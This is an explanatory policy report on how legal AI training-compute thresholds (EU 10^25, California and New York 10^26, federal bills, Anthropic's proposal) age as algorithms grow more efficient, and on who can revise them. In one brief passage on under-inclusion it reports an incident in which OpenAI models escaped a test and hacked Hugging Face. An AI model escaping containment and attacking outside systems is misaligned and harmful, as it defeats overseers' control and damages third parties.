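# Updating AI compute thresholds as algorithms become more efficient

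## What is a compute threshold, and why does it go out of date?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set it at 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines such a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares one quantity with a fixed value, and developers above that value face more scrutiny than those below it.

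Such a rule is easy to apply, but computation is only a proxy for what legislators care about, which is what a model can do and what harm might follow. Developers also keep learning to get the same ability out of less computation, so a threshold that covered only the few most capable models when a parliament adopted it will cover a different group a few years later, even if the law stays the same. Cryptographers have faced a similar problem for decades, because faster computers and better attacks weaken every key, so they publish dates after which users must stop using a given key length.

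### What the number counts

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (each a word or part of a word), checks how well the model predicted the next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. The computer does all of this through arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train the model.

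Chip makers advertise a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP when it runs for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed, and more in practice, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data.

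Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, which turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions, writes code or works through a problem. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers.

For pretraining there is a rule of thumb that anyone can apply with a pocket calculator:

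training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, which adds another 4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that model, which is under both thresholds.

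Both of these models are dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the convention is to count only those active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in its estimates for open models. Post-training compute is harder to estimate from outside. The EU's rule includes it, but Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining. That reason is much weaker now. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that frontier developers now rely heavily on post-training for reasoning and publish too little about its compute for anyone to establish a trend.

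### The case for compute as a first filter

Computation became a legal yardstick because of scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its training compute, size and data. The error in question is usually pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning; lower is better. In its simplest form a scaling law reads

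L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the error above the floor by the same proportion. Developers rely on this commercially: they train several small models, fit the curve, and read off roughly how good the large one will be before paying for it.

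Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on that regularity and on some practical advantages. Training compute is easy to calculate, either from the model's design or from records of hardware use. Developers plan the size of a run costing tens of millions of dollars before they start it, so they can tell in advance whether the model will cross the threshold, whereas tests of ability require a trained model. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, which they call optimistic, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

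They also say plainly that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. Ability can jump suddenly as loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose sharply. Some models with worrying uses, such as biological design tools, need very little compute. Heim and Koessler conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and closer testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

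Cutting compute necessarily makes a model less able only if the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. If two models from the same year were trained by similar methods, the one trained with more compute is probably better, but that inference is much weaker when one model is from 2023 and the other from 2026.

### Efficiency, and why cheaper chips are a separate matter

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. The name is a little misleading, because better data counts too, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the recent gains. The efficiency factor, written g, is the number by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability is divided each year. If reaching some ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

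C₀ / g^t

If g = 3, an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP this year will need 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, falling tenfold in about 25 months. This is roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues found for models from 2012 to 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It is a cautious choice because more recent estimates are much higher. At g = 10, the requirement falls tenfold in one year.

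Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a model trained with 10^25 FLOP one year after the base year has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A law could in principle set a threshold of "10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency", much as economists adjust for inflation by stating prices in 2023 dollars. But measuring the efficiency gain requires someone to decide when two models are equally capable, and the answer depends on the test.

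Discussions of thresholds often conflate cheaper hardware with more efficient algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates them with two functions. Hardware price performance determines b = f_h(i), the compute budget, in operations, that an investment of i dollars buys. Algorithmic efficiency determines p = f_a(b), the performance achieved with that budget. Better chips change only f_h, so more people can afford 10^25 operations, but the performance achievable with 10^25 operations stays the same.

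An example in the same paper gives a rough check on how much price performance and better algorithms each contribute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200-fold. Over those four years, price performance doubling every two years would account for a factor of 4, and algorithms that halved the required compute every nine months would account for a factor of about 40. Together they give a factor of roughly 160, close to the observed drop. Most of the drop came from better algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture.

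### Two pressures on a fixed line

Pilz and colleagues derive two consequences of falling costs from their model. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment yields better performance over time, so the biggest spenders keep advancing. In their example, the biggest spender is the first to reach some new ability X. After further efficiency gains, a mid-sized company reaches it too, and eventually an individual does, by which time the biggest spender has gone well beyond X.

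Pilz and colleagues measure investment in dollars, but legal thresholds are set in operations, so the access effect splits into two parts. Cheaper chips bring more developers over the threshold, because more of them can afford a training run of that size. Better algorithms let developers stay under the threshold with a model that would once have needed enough operations to put it well above. The performance effect makes models just under the threshold more capable every year.

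Growing budgets also increase training compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. As compute grows, more models cross a fixed threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article appeared. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

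The opposite pressure was harder to document until recently, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Some used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there rightly replied that the very largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, a 10^26 threshold meant to cover frontier models would have missed some of them in 2026.

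### Two meanings of "current"

Almost everyone who writes about compute thresholds agrees that they need updating. There is less agreement on the direction.

One aim is to hold ability constant, so that the law keeps covering any model that can do what worried its drafters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, the threshold has to come down. McCandlish takes a similar position, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26.

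The other aim is to hold the number of regulated models roughly constant, so that regulation stays focused on a few leading developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time for this reason. Epoch AI, which has projected model counts, likewise says regulators can either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold.

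The thresholds for the two aims diverge quickly. The table starts both at 10^25 and uses g = 3 for the first aim. For the second, it raises the threshold fourfold a year, matching the historical growth of training compute. This would keep the count roughly constant if smaller developers' training runs grew at the same pace.

| Years after adoption | Line that holds ability constant | Line that keeps pace with growth in training compute | Ratio |
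|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 144 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1,728 |

After three years, the two updated thresholds differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so no single number can serve both aims. The fourfold growth may not last. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that trend continues, the thresholds in the third column would level off, while those in the second would keep falling.

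Heim and Koessler call the problem a regulatory dilemma, and they do not think regulators should follow the ability column mechanically. In their view, g sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. A given ability can become less dangerous as defences improve, and regulators may learn that models they were worried about are harmless, which would justify a higher threshold. Lowering the threshold at the maximum rate would also bring in start-ups and academic groups that would struggle with the paperwork, and regulators would have to supervise them all. Raising it because hardware has become cheaper spares those groups, but society then accepts more risk, because the models no longer covered are as capable as before.

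The AI Act does not resolve this. It lets the European Commission amend the threshold to "reflect the state of the art" in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to track ability, while cheaper hardware is only ever a reason to raise it. "The state of the art" could describe either aim.

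## Which laws use compute thresholds, and who can change them?

By December 2026, three enacted laws contained a compute threshold. The European Union's was 10^25 operations, and California's and New York's were 10^26. Two earlier US federal rules also used 10^26, but the government had dropped both by mid-2025. More proposals are pending in Congress. The American texts borrow heavily from one another, so their definitions are similar, but they differ far more in who may change the number and how long a change would take.

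### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which include any model with "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Under Recital 111, that total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (data that one model produces to train another), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

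Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that a model will meet it. A company planning a large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties that follow, which include assessing and reducing risks and reporting incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

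A model's classification can change in either direction without a change to the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold may contest the classification by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes how the Commission's July 2025 guidelines handle such challenges. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. So if a very efficient developer built a frontier model with 8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could designate it under current law. But the Commission would have to designate such models one at a time, and it would first have to find each one, because the compute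 presumption would not have prompted the developer to report it.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary, though the Commission judges when that is. It also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators alongside the threshold. A delegated act is secondary law that the Commission adopts by itself after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, cannot rewrite a delegated act, but either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. No American statute in force provides a comparably quick way to change a threshold.

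The European Commission has hinted that it expects the threshold to rise. Its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the purpose of an update is to make sure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". Keeping the regulated group small in this way means raising the threshold as long as training runs keep growing. The document is not binding, though, and a future Commission worried about cheap, capable models could read the same article as a reason to lower the threshold.

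In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus but left the compute threshold in Article 51 at 10^25. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the package changed, and Article 51 is not marked.

### Two federal rules that did not last

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above that size, including how they protected the model's weights (its parameters) and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was far lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

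Both figures were placeholders. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the Secretary could raise or lower the thresholds without a vote in Congress. This was formally the most flexible arrangement any government has tried, but it was also the easiest to abolish. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had replaced the placeholders. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills back to the order.

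The AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, used 10^26 as a threshold for export controls. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least that much compute. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since blocking its export would achieve little when foreign buyers could already download a better model for free.

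That second exemption made the rule partly a relative threshold. As open models improved, more closed models would have dropped out of the licensing requirement without officials having to act. This made little difference when the rule came out, because even Meta's largest Llama 3 model was trained with well under 10^26 operations. The mechanism could only loosen the rule. That is reasonable for an export control but would be perverse in a safety law, because the publication of one dangerous open model would free every closed model of similar ability from oversight. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies had to comply.

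### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting only floating-point operations would miss any training done in whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike the EU's recital, the definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data.

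Anyone who trains such a model, or starts training and intends to pass 10^26, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *Large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

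No agency can change the Californian number. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions. The statute gives it several considerations to weigh:

- consistency with federal law and international standards;
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them;
- how simple the test is;
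- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three are much the same as the advantages Heim and Koessler claim for compute, so the department would have some trouble recommending a test of a model's abilities instead, even if it thought such a test was a better measure of danger.

The statute is also unusually clear about which aim an update should serve. The department must keep the definition fitted to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the definition has to track the most advanced models. In the bill's opening findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

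SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and signed that September. If legislators acted on the first recommendations at the same speed, and the amendment took effect on the usual date of the following 1 January, a new threshold would apply from 2028, over two years after SB 53 was signed. At an efficiency factor of 3, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about twelvefold by then.

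New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first rather different from California's law but is now close to it. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), a law firm's summary, Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's 10^26 threshold, counting method and $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for the office that supervises them.

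The amendments removed a cost test that would have raised the bill's threshold automatically as hardware got cheaper, whether or not the models no longer covered were safe. The original bill covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would already have been the stricter of the two. If chips kept doubling in price performance every two years, it would have excluded models below 2.9 × 10^26 operations two years later.

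New York's updating clause is less detailed than California's. From January 2028, the new office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". The Act does not require the office to review the compute threshold, or specify what it should consider if it does. The office can also make rules to implement the Act and to add reporting or publication requirements, but the rulemaking provision does not mention the threshold. Because the threshold is in the Act's definitions, changing it almost certainly requires the legislature to pass another law.

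### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, copies the 10^26 compute threshold and California's method of counting compute. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also undergo assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

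The July text has the most detailed updating clause of any American bill or law covered here. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with reasons. The official would have to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. The clause is flawed because it would only let the official "increase" the thresholds, not lower them if efficiency gains made models below them a catastrophic risk.

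Suppose the bill became law and some dangerous ability then took 2 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. With g = 3, a developer could reach the same ability two years later with 2.2 × 10^25. At the first review, the Under Secretary could publish a finding that the threshold now missed such models, but could not lower it. One argument for this limit is that it stops an agency from extending its own authority to companies that Congress never meant to regulate. But lowering the threshold, the correction most likely to be needed, would require a new act of Congress, while raising it, which is less urgent, could be done through an ordinary rulemaking with public comment and 180 days' notice.

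Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two proposals from the week of 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from a small group of members that includes one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. California's and New York's thresholds could therefore remain alongside a different federal threshold.

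Besides deciding which models the law covers, the SAFE AI draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, so the government could end up capping compute, which now mainly triggers paperwork. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

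### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might escape it. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US threshold ten times lower. The framework would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may keep falling, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

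In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates disliked the bill because it made dangerous models hard to block and set no standards for evaluators, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws.

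David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the bill's compute threshold. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, and that small firms would struggle with costs that rich laboratories can absorb.

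If compute were the only condition, Sacks would have a strong case, because 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the framework also has a money test, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise proposes applying the rules "only" to companies above the revenue or spending line. Training one $7 million model would leave a firm far below that line. The objection applies better to the EU's presumption, which uses the same compute number without a money test. Against the framework, it holds only as a claim about what will "eventually" happen. More companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as the industry grows, and nearly all of them will be able to afford 10^25 operations, so in time the compute condition would exclude hardly anyone and the money test alone would determine which companies the rules cover.

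The comparison with 10^27 is also weaker than it looks, because McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26. IT之家 reports that he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and more of its models would come under the rules. He considers that reasonable. His statement partly answers the suspicion that Anthropic wants a rule to burden its competitors, and it is the closest the company has come to a reply. It does not address what compliance would cost a smaller company, and Anthropic has to rely on the money test for that.

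### The instruments compared

The size test in the table determines which developers have the heavier duties. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws also triggers some lighter duties for developers of any size.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Number | Size test | Who can change the number | Direction and pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Either way; three to six months for objections |
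| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Secretary of Commerce | Either way; no fixed timetable |
| AI Diffusion rule | Withdrawn May 2025 | 10^26 | None | Commerce Department | By new rule; also loosened automatically as open models improved |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Legislature, with yearly advice due from January 2027 | Either way; needs a new statute |
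| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Legislature, with yearly reports from 2028 | Either way; needs a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill, since revised | 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion, over three years | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only; review every two years, 180 days' notice |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million or R&D over $1 billion, per year | Not settled; an agency reviews the criteria | Yearly review |

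None of these powers has yet led to a new threshold. The EU's threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, nearly a year after the duties attached to it began. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and New York's first report is due a year later. Legislators have rewritten only one coverage test, New York's, where they dropped the $100 million condition to match California. That change took a little over three months.

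## How do fixed compute thresholds fail?

A compute threshold that nobody revises can go wrong in five ways:

- **Under-inclusion:** the rule fails to cover models that its drafters wanted to cover.
- **Over-inclusion:** the rule covers models that they did not want to cover.
- **Loss of correlation:** the number of operations stops tracking ability, so no number separates strong models from weak ones.
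- **Strategic behaviour:** developers arrange their training to finish below the line.
- **Legal delay:** a correction is already out of date when it takes effect.

The same law can be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive, and these problems need opposite corrections. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and still exceeds the EU's threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally able model two years later with 4.2 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. The EU's presumption would then cover the old model but not the new one.

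### Frontier models below the line

The best evidence that fixed thresholds cover too few models is Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated McCandlish's statement in an article that also published the company's pretraining losses since 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan explains that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss.

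The figure is for a single model's training and, like the legal count, includes post-training. Neither man named the models below 10^26 or gave a figure for any of them, so "considerably less" could mean 5 × 10^25 or close to 10^25. It is also unclear whether the totals include the computation Anthropic used to generate synthetic data. The disclosure covers only Anthropic, and McCandlish said, as IT之家 reports, that the company has no access to other developers' training figures.

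"Most" is a weak word here because it covers Anthropic's small models, which nobody expected to exceed 10^26. The important part of the statement is that some *frontier* models were below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who publishes estimates of training compute, tried to work out which ones. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. That would leave Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below the threshold.

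How bad the gap is depends a good deal on whether California's threshold covered Opus 5.5, which came out in September. If Nesov is right, it did. If not, the state's definition of a frontier model excluded a model that outscored Anthropic's August release, Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score.

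Even a model well above a threshold gives only temporary protection, because other developers can later match it with less compute. If a model took k times the threshold, equally able models will drop below the line after

t = ln(k) / ln(g) years

Nesov supposes, for the sake of argument, that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, three times a threshold of 10^26 (k = 3). If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year (g = 3), an equally able model could be trained with compute below the threshold after one year. At g = 10, this would take less than six months. Nesov also guesses that the training methods that became available in 2026 alone reduce the compute needed by about a factor of 3. If so, a developer could already match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations.

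Kaplan goes further and expects that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers spend huge amounts of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The experiments make the final run so efficient, but the definitions in the three enacted laws leave them out. A company could therefore double its total compute while the amount counted under those laws falls.

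Some evidence suggests the problem is getting worse. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the losses OpenAI had published for 13 of its models on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Their fitted line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If algorithms and data caused most of the change, a fixed threshold will go out of date much faster than it used to. But the fall in loss may also reflect larger training runs, and the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) notes that gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index have not sped up nearly as much. For now, this evidence is a reason to review thresholds more often, but it is not enough to calculate a new one.

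The effect of under-inclusion depends on whether a duty applies to a company or to a model. In California, one training run above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer. If Mythos or Fable exceeded that line, Anthropic has to meet the company-level duties, such as publishing a safety framework, however much compute its other models used. Duties tied to a frontier model, such as the report at release, do not apply to an Opus model trained with 8 × 10^25. A rival efficient enough to keep every run below 10^26 would avoid both kinds of duty.

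McCandlish also cited a real incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He argued that the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside the rules. This is weaker evidence than the figures for Claude. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But the reporting duty has a severity test as well as a compute test, and most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A hack that injured nobody might have failed the severity test however large the model was. OpenAI evidently thought the law too weak in some respect, because in August it asked California to strengthen the statute, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB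 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### Too many models above it

Kumar and Manning produced the standard forecast of over-inclusion. They first project how much compute the AI industry will have each year and how much of it will go to training. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, in proportions taken from past years, and count how many models exceed each threshold. They repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a range.

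| Threshold | Forecast (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | median of 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025 to 2028 |

The number of new models above each of the two fixed thresholds grows every year. The number above the relative threshold, in the last row, stays almost flat because that threshold rises with the largest training run. If a fixed threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run, and the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold falls to 1/160 of the largest run after two years and 1/640 after three. It then covers every new model above that level, including those from firms far behind the leading developers.

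The forecast also bears on the dispute over whether the American threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. At both ends of the forecast's range, the lower threshold would cover slightly more than twice as many models by the end of 2028. This would increase a regulator's work, but by far less than tenfold. The number of companies covered would grow by even less, since a large developer may release several covered models in a year.

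Epoch AI's projection of model counts uses a similar approach and reaches a similar conclusion. Each of its scenarios has an 80% interval that reflects uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models. An 80% interval is narrower than a 90% interval for the same forecast, so the widths of the two studies' ranges are not directly comparable. Epoch AI warns that its counts are probably too low for thresholds far behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its criteria for notability. Kumar and Manning rely on Epoch AI's data for how compute was spread across past models, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears.

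Anthropic's disclosure may undermine these forecasts, because they rely partly on outside estimates of the compute used for closed models. McCandlish says that outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's compute. Nesov, for example, had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but cut that estimate to roughly a quarter after the disclosure.

If every estimate in the data were four times too high, each model count would arrive a year later than forecast, because training compute grows fourfold a year. The forecast for the end of 2028 would then describe the end of 2029. This scenario probably overstates the error, because developers of open models often publish their parameter and token counts, from which anyone can calculate the compute, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The forecast for 10^25 should be more reliable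 than the one for 10^26, because a model whose estimate drops from 3 × 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^25 falls below 10^26 but stays above 10^25. Epoch AI also undercounts smaller models, which is an error in the opposite direction.

The projected growth is more doubtful than the starting level. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep spending more on larger training runs. If Kaplan is right, they can spend the extra money on experiments and reinforcement learning instead, while the compute used for each final model grows slowly or not at all. The number of models above 10^26 would then fall well short of the forecasts, and over-inclusion would be a smaller problem than legislators have been told to expect.

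Covering many models is a failure only if the law is meant to cover just the leading ones. If the law is meant to cover models based on their ability, 200 models may all belong under it. Old or badly trained models are the clearest cases of over-inclusion under either aim, because their developers used a lot of compute to get little ability.

### Ability that the count misses

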